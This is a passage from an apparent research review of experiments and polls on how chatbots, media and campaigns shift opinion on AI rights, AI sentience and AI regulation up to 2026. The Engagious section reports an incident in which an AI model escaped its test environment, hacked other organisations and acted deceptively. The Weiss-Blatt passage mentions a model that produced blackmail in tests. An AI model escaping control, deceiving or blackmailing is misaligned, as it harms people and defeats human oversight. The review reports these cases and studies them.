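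*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also reports shifts that lasted two weeks, but it had only 53 participants, 47 of whom came back. People rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the first rating was above the middle of the 9-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. In both cases, ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again, even without persuasion. The comparison scenarios were a poor check on this effect because their ratings started near the middle, but Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled it out as the explanation.

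The conversations changed how wrong people thought an act was, but they had no consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted for it. A person might likewise come to think that harming a digital human is wrong without wanting anyone fined for it.

The closest parallel to a campaign for AI rights is an experiment on support for transgender rights. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,877 US adults either to a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o or to no conversation. GPT-4o argued for transgender rights and tailored its case to each person's moral values. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the gain had gone a week later.

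News, politicians and friends probably challenge people's views on transgender rights more than their views on abstract dilemmas. Few people hear anything about the rights of digital humans, so a change in their views might last longer. If AI rights became a partisan issue, the experiment on transgender rights would be the better guide to how long a change would last. The missing one-month follow-up could have shown whether the change lasted while the subject was still obscure.

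### One conversation and eight weeks of ordinary use

Even a lasting change in opinion matters only if people hear the argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. It divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Paid survey participants always receive the message, so the experiments above test only the second step.

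Velez and colleagues tested both hidden and open persuasion by chatbots. They built a working chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a month to get used to it, some participants spent eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

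| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert one. One reason is that the covert argument seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the treated participants' conversations, and 40% of those participants never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues added features that nudged people towards economic topics. When they accounted for people the argument never reached, the estimated effect was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert remarks naming the policy were also short and made in passing, with a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open one.

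Participants given the covert version also rated the service as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing customers.

The 12.5-point rise in the digital-human study therefore estimates the effect of argument on people who agree to be argued with, which most people never do. If the ten-to-one ratio held, covert argument would raise the rating by about 1.2 points. That figure is not a forecast, because AI differs from basic income in one relevant respect.

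When a user asks a chatbot whether it minds being switched off, any answer is a message about AI's moral standing. A companion chatbot that simulates emotion sends a similar message in every conversation, even without making an argument. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks of that kind of contact slightly raised belief in AI consciousness.

### A warning before the conversation

If a chatbot argued for or against AI rights, a short notice beforehand might make it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 3,208 Americans, that tested such a notice. Before talking to a chatbot that would argue against their opinion, some participants read that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. The first experiment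 was about housing policy and used GPT-4.1, and the second covered 15 political questions and used Grok 4.5.

Without the warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position. The warning cut this shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this did not significantly reduce the shift further. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not significant.

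The warning may have made people weigh the arguments more carefully, or it may have made them feel less obliged to agree, in which case part of what it removed was a demand effect. Answers given right after the conversation can't separate these explanations, but a follow-up some weeks later could, because differences due only to politeness should disappear by then.

Orchinik and Rand didn't test the warning on questions about AI itself. If it worked as well on those questions, it would reduce the rise in the digital-human study from 12.5 points to about 6.5. But its text includes the claim that language models "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", which seems unsuitable for people who are about to judge whether a machine has a mind, because it attributes motives to the machine. A plainer version could say that companies and other people can instruct a chatbot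 to take sides.

The warning also doesn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Orchinik and Rand call for methods that make people more discerning without making them more sceptical of everything. They chose political questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, but whether a digital being can suffer may have a true answer. A notice that halves the effect of every argument would weaken correct arguments as much as manipulative ones.

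## National surveys repeated from 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2026, Americans saw far more of AI than any experiment could show them. The Sentience Institute tracked public opinion over those years with its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the source of many of the questions in the experiments above. The institute asked the same 86 questions of five separate samples of US adults, in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, with between 1,099 and 1,344 people in each.

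The table compares the first and last waves. The 2021 figures come from *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022). The 2026 figures come from *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026) and *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media.

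| Statement | 2021 | 2026 | Change (points) | Size of change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 75% | 64% | −11 | 6.1 |
| Sentient AIs deserve a place in the moral circle | 48% | 37% | −11 | 5.8 |
| Support for welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% | −8 | 4.1 |
| Support for legal rights for sentient AIs | 37% | 31% | −6 | 3.3 |
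| Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% | +11 | 5.9 |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80% | 85% | +5 | 3.3 |
| AI may harm future generations | 69% | 82% | +13 | 7.6 |
| Some existing AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% | −1 | 0.7 |

Gault describes the 82% as people who think sentient machines "will be harmful to humans". Gault's 2021 figure of 69% matches a milder item from that year, that robots and AIs "may be harmful to future generations", so the table uses that wording.

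Nationally, support for bans rose while concern for AI fell, whereas one of the Corion experiments raised both.

### How much of the change could be chance

The standard error measures how much a percentage would typically vary by chance between samples drawn on the same day. For a proportion p among n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the question about respect, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,232), or about 1.2 points, for 2021 and about 1.3 points for 2026. The standard error of the difference between the two waves is √(1.2² + 1.3²), or about 1.8 points.

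The 11-point fall is therefore about six standard errors. If opinion hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million repeats of the surveys. The one-point fall in the belief that some AIs are already sentient is about two-thirds of a standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

The changes between 2021 and 2023 were less certain. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% to 71%, slightly more than two standard errors, which would be significant if it were the only result. But Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 items and indices across the two waves, and about five would look significant by chance if nothing had really changed. After the researchers corrected for this, nine changes remained significant, including a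 rise in perceived threat but not the fall in respect. By 2026, the fall in respect since 2021 was nearly three times as large, which suggests that the earlier drop was real.

The percentages also leave out everyone who chose "no opinion", because Pauketat and colleagues divide the number of people who agreed at least somewhat by the number who expressed a view. Suppose that, out of 100 people in 2021, 60 agreed, 20 disagreed and 20 had no opinion. Agreement would be 60/80, or 75%. If 14 of the people with no opinion had come to disagree by 2026 and nobody else had changed, it would be 60/94, or 64%. The whole published fall could therefore have happened without any supporters changing sides. Researchers can check this in the AIMS data, which the institute publishes.

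Each wave also questions new people, so the survey measures changes in overall opinion but can't establish whether the people who became more worried about AI are the same ones who stopped thinking it deserves respect.

### Errors that the margin of error leaves out

The institute gives a margin of error of about three points. That figure assumes random selection, but AIMS participants are volunteers from commercial panels, balanced to match the census. The researchers call the samples nationally representative, which is reasonable for age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income but may not be true for traits the census doesn't record, such as interest in technology.

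Results also depend on where participants are recruited. Pauketat and colleagues found that support for a ban in 2024 was nine points higher in the AIMS panels than on Prolific, a gap of nearly five standard errors. AIMS participants were also more likely to say that sentient AIs already exist (17% versus 11%). Comparing the 2021 AIMS figure of 58% with the 2024 Prolific figure of 57% would suggest that support for a ban hadn't changed, although it had risen by eight points in the AIMS panels.

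The trend is more reliable than any single percentage, because a constant bias cancels out when one wave is subtracted from another. But the bias may have changed over time. For instance, if people who take online surveys adopted chatbots faster than everyone else, the panels would have become less representative of the public on AI.

### Why the ban has two figures for 2023

In the institute's main survey, support for a ban on sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 69% in 2026. The institute has also published a figure of 69% for 2023. Comparing that figure with the 2026 result makes support look flat.

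The 69% for 2023 comes from a supplementary survey that Pauketat and colleagues ran between May and July of that year, overlapping with the main wave. Both surveys included the same statement about a ban, but it appeared among questions about the moral treatment of sentient AIs in the main survey and among questions about AI risk and safety in the supplement. The researchers also dropped the word "sentient" from several neighbouring items in the supplement. The seven-point gap between the two surveys is about three and a half standard errors, and it is larger than the four-point rise in the main survey between late 2021 and spring 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

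Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two surveys, so other differences could have contributed. But an emphasis frame should have this kind of effect, so a pollster may shift support for a ban by several points without changing the question's wording.

Another survey found no majority for a ban. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults, along with 582 AI researchers, in May 2024. They asked about AI with "subjective experience", the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems and 41% disagreed. Excluding people who did neither, as the AIMS percentages exclude "no opinion" answers, raises support only to 43%, far below the 66% that AIMS recorded six months later.

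One explanation is that people may feel less need to ask for a ban when they can also ask for regulation. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person a random seven of 14 statements, which covered milder measures as well as bans, and 66% of the public agreed that governments should regulate these systems now. The AIMS scale also has no neutral midpoint, so people with weak views must lean one way or choose "no opinion". The phrase "sentient robots" may also remind people of films more readily than "subjective experience" does.

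Support for preventing AI with subjective experience also depended on who would act. The public agreed by 41% to 31% that developers should never choose to build such AI, but rejected a government ban by the same margin. Some people evidently think nobody should build it but don't want a law against it.

### Support for legal protection

In the first AIMS wave, 37% supported legal rights for AI, and another survey from the same period found similar support. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, asked 1,061 US adults on Prolific about nine groups, including animals, companies and people not yet born. About 35% accepted or leaned towards letting sentient AI bring a lawsuit in at least some cases, and 33% thought at least some sentient AIs should count as persons in law. Both figures were the lowest for any group.

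Martínez and Winter also asked how much the law should protect each group, from 0 to 100. Sentient AI averaged 50, just above companies (48) and well below animals (73) and the environment (85). Participants rated the law's current protection of sentient AI at 24. That rating is probably guesswork, because Martínez and Winter told them to assume that sentient AI exists, and almost no legal protection is designed for it. The gap between 24 and 50 is therefore weak evidence that people want new laws.

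Dreksler and colleagues found a similar ranking. Their respondents were much less willing to protect AI with subjective experience than to protect animals or the environment, and their support for protecting it was closer to their support for protecting businesses. The researchers also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system has subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration. The median answer was 67%, while the median estimate of the chance that any current system has subjective experience was 5%. If those answers are sincere, a portrayal would have to shift the typical person's belief very far before it produced any moral concern, and in the Emma experiments even unanimous expert opinion shifted belief only a little.

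### Polls on risk and regulation in 2026

Support for restrictions is high but falls as they become stricter. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed US adults in September 2026, shortly after warnings about rogue AI agents. In that poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options on the pace of development, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

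Thirty percent of respondents would stop powerful AI, while 69% of those asked two months later would ban sentient AI. The questions differed in wording and format, but part of the gap may reflect what people would lose under each measure. Powerful AI already helps people at work, whereas hardly anyone would lose anything they use today if sentient AI were banned.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Much of the support for restrictions may therefore come from distrust of the people who control AI, and a film about a rebellious android would hardly affect that distrust.

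Other repeated surveys differ on how much general attitudes have changed. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults in early 2025 and found that worry about AI had been rising since 2023, though most people still worried little. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed views on AI's risks and benefits, much as they had in 2022. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September 2026. The AIMS items on harm are about whether AI *may* hurt people, which someone can come to believe while still finding AI useful.

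### Why the trend can't be credited to portrayals

The changes in the AIMS survey are about as large as those in some experiments. Using the bell-curve conversion, a fall from 75% to 64% is a standardised difference of about 0.32, and the rise in support for a ban is about 0.30. In the one experiment where describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans, the effect was 0.30. Changing portrayals could plausibly have moved opinion this far over five years, but so could several other things that changed in that time.

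Apart from media portrayals, the most obvious influence on public opinion about AI is people's own use of it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model in the previous week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. They could have formed these views from their own experience, without any media coverage.

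Fear for jobs and the environment grew too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about losing his job. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) describes this rising concern, along with worries about data centres' effects on electricity prices, power cuts and water supplies. Data centres also became an issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns, and the heads of leading AI companies themselves called for a slowdown.

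Alarming coverage and chatbot use rose together across the five waves, so the surveys can't separate their effects. The 11-point fall in respect could come entirely from coverage or entirely from use. Coverage could also have lowered respect by 20 points while friendlier experiences with chatbots raised it by nine.

Media coverage is also not independent of the other influences on public opinion. Journalists reported on layoffs because people were losing jobs, and on rogue agents because companies disclosed them. When an event and its coverage happen at about the same time, a survey can't show how people would have reacted to the event without the coverage.

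Comparing individuals is a better test of media influence than following the national trend. The AIMS researchers ask people how often they read or watch material about robots and AI, including fiction, news and academic papers. In 2021, those who did so more often showed more moral consideration for AI on five of six indices, while owning an AI or robotic device predicted none of the six. Pauketat and colleagues suggested that stories and information might shape opinion more than devices do.

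The 2023 wave counts against the simple idea that exposure to such material increases moral consideration. People reported significantly more exposure than in 2021, but perceived threat rose, and support for respecting sentient AIs and protecting their welfare slipped. The 2021 link may have arisen from self-selection. Alternatively, exposure may have raised sympathy in 2021, but the material may have become more alarming after ChatGPT. The survey question doesn't distinguish a robot romance from an article about extinction.

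Researchers could compare the five-year trend among people who follow AI closely with the trend among people who don't. If portrayals were the main cause, opinion should have moved further in the first group. People choose how closely they follow AI, which could distort this comparison, so the test would work better with repeated surveys of the same people.

### Rival readings of the fall in moral concern

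One possible cause is a famous claim made in 2022 by Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, that the company's language model LaMDA was self-aware. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* argues that this alerted the public to the possibility of soon living with sentient AIs. Critics in the press called the claim premature or a distraction from more urgent risks, so most people who heard of it probably also heard that it was wrong.

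The AIMS waves are too far apart to measure the effect of Lemoine's claim. The first ended in December 2021 and the second began in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the first round of extinction warnings. The share of people who think some AI is already sentient was about the same in both waves. People attributed more emotions and feelings to AI in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 those ratings had returned to their 2021 level. If the claim persuaded anyone, the effect was too small or too brief to show in these surveys.

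Familiarity may also explain the trend. People who use a chatbot to write emails may come to see AI as a tool, and AIMS respondents in 2026 felt less socially connected to AI than earlier respondents had. According to the subheading of Gault's article, people dislike AI more the more they interact with it, but the survey shows only that use and dislike both rose in the country as a whole. In the 2024 wave, people with more exposure to AI had more moral concern for it. Seeing chatbots as tools might also have little to do with the trend, since the questions about respect and rights concern AIs defined as sentient.

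Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the institute, emphasised general resentment in his interview with Gault. He said AI had gone from science fiction to a personal and political issue, and mentioned job losses, data centres and "slop" (low-quality AI-made content). Most people have no clear idea of a sentient AI, so they may answer questions about one based on their feelings about the AI companies and products they know. If so, the fall in moral concern is weak evidence that views about sentience have changed, and it might reverse if the industry became more popular.

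That reading also fits a change in how the attitudes relate. In 2021, people's support for bans was unrelated to their moral consideration of sentient AIs. In the 2023 supplement, caution and concern were negatively correlated. Pauketat and colleagues warned then that continued news about AI's risks might reduce moral consideration for AIs. However, the supplement's emphasis on risk may have created some of that correlation by encouraging people to answer every question as a friend or an opponent of AI.

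Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, offers a more specific explanation for the 2026 results. In the institute's announcement, she says that people "react against the moral inclusion of sentient AIs" as if such AIs already existed. On this view, Americans are resisting a claim they expect to face, as people may resist the claims of a rival group. The share who want AI to be subservient rose from 80% to 85%, which fits this explanation. The share who think sentient AI exists held steady at 17%, but that doesn't refute the explanation, because people can feel threatened by something they only expect.

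If Pauketat is right that people are reacting against moral inclusion, concern should have fallen most among those who expect sentient AI soon. If Anthis is right that their answers express a general resentment, it should have fallen most among those who feel threatened by AI, regardless of when they expect it to become sentient. The institute asks about both timing and threat in every wave, so anyone with the data could compare the two explanations. The answer matters to the institute, which aims to widen the circle of beings that people care about, because the remedy depends on which explanation is right.

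## Campaigns and message tests by organisations with a stake

The Sentience Institute, campaigners for tighter rules, political parties and groups funded by AI companies all measure opinion on AI and hope to change it. Their research can be useful, because anyone about to spend millions on advertising has a strong reason to find out what works. But they choose which messages to test, what counts as success and which results to release.

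### Which warnings people find compelling

The Seismic Foundation wants the public to press governments for AI safety rules. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, argue that politicians won't stand up to the industry's lobbying until voters care more about AI, and that warnings of extinction haven't made them care. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or comes close to doing so).

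Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the participant chose the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs scored best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored worst.

A ranking can't show whether any of the messages works. Jobs messages would rank above extinction messages if they got 30% and 20% of people to sign a petition, but also if they got 3% and 2%. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't compare people's views before and after, so the test doesn't measure whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

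People may also find a message compelling because they already agree with it. In an earlier Seismic survey in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Someone who already fears for their job may pick the jobs message every time without changing their mind, while an extinction message that strikes them as odd might still change what they believe. Participants in Seismic's focus groups also cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the risk to politics, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

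The paper's abstract also overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, when it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message can sharply lower a theme's average. A line about an AI therapist did this to mental health, which would have averaged about zero without it. The wording may also explain some of the low score for existential risk.

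A randomised trial gives better evidence. According to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a preregistered trial that measured 3,467 British adults' willingness to act on different AI harms. Extinction was the least mobilising. Social Change Lab had planned eight groups per study in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept to that number, each group had about 430 people, enough to detect a small effect. Willingness to act is closer to what campaigners want than whether people find a message compelling, though many people who say they would write to a politician never do.

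The two studies are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines make people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe, because someone can accept that a danger exists and still see nothing to do about it.

### A warning with a real example

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers far from their own lives. They concede that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

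The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, in July and August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each line.

The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, named after a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers participants had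 seen as speculation now seemed real to them.

Describing the incident apparently helped, as one would expect if the danger had merely seemed remote. If fear of death were the main obstacle, such a vivid example should have made people more defensive. However, Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the risks sound like Hollywood. To isolate the effect of the incident, Engagious would have had to give half the participants the new script without it.

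Engagious also doesn't state in its summary who paid for the research, how many people took part or what the dial scores were, so readers can't check its claim that the effect was "sizable".

The new script prompted participants to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and several other films and series. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like fantasy. In these groups, the films seem to have helped people make sense of a real event, so their effect may depend on whether people also hear about a real example.

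Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, as the opposition to the pro-safety script it was refining, and found its arguments weak. Participants doubted its claims about health and food production, and didn't accept that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. But an AI company would probably have written a stronger script.

Campaigners may not need to frighten people to win their support. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including a compulsory off switch and government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A warning might still make people care more about policies they already favour. Trippenbach and colleagues see getting people to care more as the main problem, because the public ranks AI low among its concerns, but neither they nor Engagious measured whether any message raised that ranking.

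### Hopes for *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc*, a documentary about a father-to-be who tries to make sense of AI, opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, appears in it and hopes it will be as influential as *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media that also featured him. In Netflix Junkie's *The Next 'Social Dilemma'?* (2026), he says that 150 million people saw the earlier film and that it contributed to bans on social media for children under 16. He argues that change requires "global public pressure".

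Audience size doesn't measure persuasion, and Harris cites no measurement of either film's effect on its viewers' opinions. Between the 2020 film and the bans, a whistleblower released Facebook's internal research, and parents and politicians campaigned for new rules, so the bans might have come without the film.

*The AI Doc* ends with a call to action from Harris and a QR code that leads to a campaign website. The organisers can count scans, but people who buy a ticket to a film about AI's dangers may already have wanted to act. A cheap test would be to question people at random outside cinemas, half on the way in and half on the way out. Both groups would have chosen to see the film, and nobody would answer the same question twice. A repeat survey some weeks later could show whether any difference lasted.

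The film's critics have a stake too. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, points out in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that Harris's centre received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction. She also accuses the film of misleading viewers when an interviewee describes an AI model that learned to blackmail someone "on its own", although the researchers at Anthropic had tried hundreds of prompts to produce that behaviour. A claim like this may persuade viewers in the cinema but lose its effect if they later learn the details, which is another reason to survey them more than once.

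### Telling people that AI isn't conscious

The FrameWorks Institute is a non-profit in Washington that advises advocates on how to talk about social issues. It wants the public to see AI as a human-made technology that can reproduce social inequality and needs regulation. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are".

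FrameWorks reports that this addition made people talk less about AI as sentient. In focus groups and interviews, people who had thought AI might take over seemed reassured. The added sentence thus appears to have made people both less likely to see a mind in AI and less afraid of it. In the Corion experiment, by contrast, describing AI as sentient raised both concern for AI and support for bans. If so, the definition would be unhelpful both to campaigners who warn of an AI takeover and to advocates of AI rights.

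The evidence for the effect on beliefs about sentience is limited. In a FrameWorks pilot survey, 250 people on Prolific rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", then read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. The survey had no group that read no definition, so the change in ratings may come partly from answering twice. Fifty-two participants (about 21%) said the definition had changed their understanding, or about ten per definition if they were evenly spread.

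FrameWorks also ran three much better experiments in 2022 and 2023, with 7,867 adults in total and a control group in each. In the first, with 1,557 people, one group read a definition saying that AI has no awareness or consciousness, and the survey included questions about whether AI can develop a consciousness or feel emotions. Comparing that group with the control group would show directly whether the definition changes beliefs about sentience, but the charts in FrameWorks' methods supplement don't include that comparison.

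The charts cover only seven of the 32 messages in the three experiments. Organisations often release only what worked, which can make a useless message look effective. The third experiment tested 14 messages against a control group, with about 225 people per group. Even if none of the messages had any effect, the best one would typically score about 0.11 standard deviations above the control group by chance. That is nearly as large as the effect of Palm and colleagues' risk article on support for regulation.

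The effects FrameWorks did publish are modest. Explaining that people work on AI at every stage reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% in one version and 6.2% in another. A message comparing AI to an echo of society's biases raised awareness that biased AI can cause harm by 6.5% when it mentioned powerful interests, and by an insignificant 1.8% when it didn't.

Each FrameWorks Institute experiment also asked about eight to ten regulatory proposals, such as compulsory audits, but no chart shows the results. Yet *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute's advice to campaigners, states that describing AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation. Its evidence for this comes mostly from interviews, in which participants began to suggest solutions such as industry rules. If the experiments had shown a clear rise in support, FrameWorks would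 have had good reason to publish it.

FrameWorks also advises against metaphors which imply that AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows". In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, such wording made almost no difference in a single session, while videos that made explicit claims about AI's capacities changed beliefs. The sentence denying consciousness therefore probably has more effect than the choice of verbs. FrameWorks presents that sentence as fact, and recommends it largely because it calms people and opens a conversation about policy. Those are reasons to expect it to work, but they don't show whether it will stay true as AI systems change.

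### Industry money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors funded both sides of the political fight over regulation. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table draws on Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

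| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores, a New York candidate who co-wrote a state AI safety law | Over $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

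Leading the Future's leaders say they are countering people who want to slow AI down and keep American workers from its benefits. In Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, a campaign-finance lawyer replies that a few rich donors are pressing politicians to adopt the industry's agenda "regardless of what voters actually want". Public First is open to similar suspicion, since Anthropic can easily afford safety rules that might burden its smaller rivals. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a related non-profit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

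Neither network appears to have published any tests of its messages, so their advertising is the best clue to what they found. Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, began a $10 million campaign for a single federal standard in late 2025, with a plan for 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches 10 million campaign pushing uniform national policy* (2025). By August 2026 it had about $50 million and was preparing to promote data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It also paid social media influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a national security threat, according to doc.surf's *Leading the Future*, which credits the story to Wired.

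One of the network's early election ads, for the Texas candidate Chris Gober, praised him as a Trump conservative and, KION reported, didn't mention AI directly. The first ad from Public First's affiliate supported a senator's bill to protect children online, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Both sides seem to have decided that other subjects would win more votes than AI, but this is only a guess about their private research, since single-issue groups in American politics often advertise on whatever helps their candidate.

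AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, but the elections went badly for the industry. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In October, Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

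These results are weak evidence of whether the advertising changed opinions. A candidate can lose even if an ad won over thousands of voters. Bores lost his primary despite $15 million from Public First, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a vote for light regulation. The networks mostly avoided close races in the general election, and Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested ones.

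Counting easy races inflates a campaign group's success rate, just as leaving out failed messages does. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI super PACs. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

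Campaigners could measure an ad's influence by choosing at random which areas see it and then surveying people in all of them. Late in the campaign, Democrats spent $4 million on ads about AI in four swing House districts. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, describes this as a test of voters' anxiety. But the party chose those districts because they were close, not at random, so if it gained votes there, a national swing against Republicans could be the reason.

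### Who writes the questions

Outsiders have tested some of the industry's arguments. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies showed American voters anonymous quotations from Altman, Andreessen, the presidential adviser David Sacks, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. Voters agreed most with the Pope, then Hawley. Removing the names was a good idea because it kept people from reacting to the speaker. But the institute, a conservative think tank, also chose the quotations. A different selection might have put someone else first, since a pope's general appeal to human dignity is easier to agree with than an executive's forecast.

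The answers a poll offers matter as much as its statements. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose an outright ban on more powerful AI, but no more than 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. An advocate could truthfully report either figure alone as the level of support for a ban. The institute published both, along with its finding that 78% prefer mandatory standards to no regulation.

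Political parties commission research to learn what wins votes. Blue Rose Research (2026), which works for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people in March 2026. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, accused Blue Rose of asking leading questions and offering false choices. It objected especially to Blue Rose measuring how far an exaggerated claim about job losses moved voters towards Democratic candidates.

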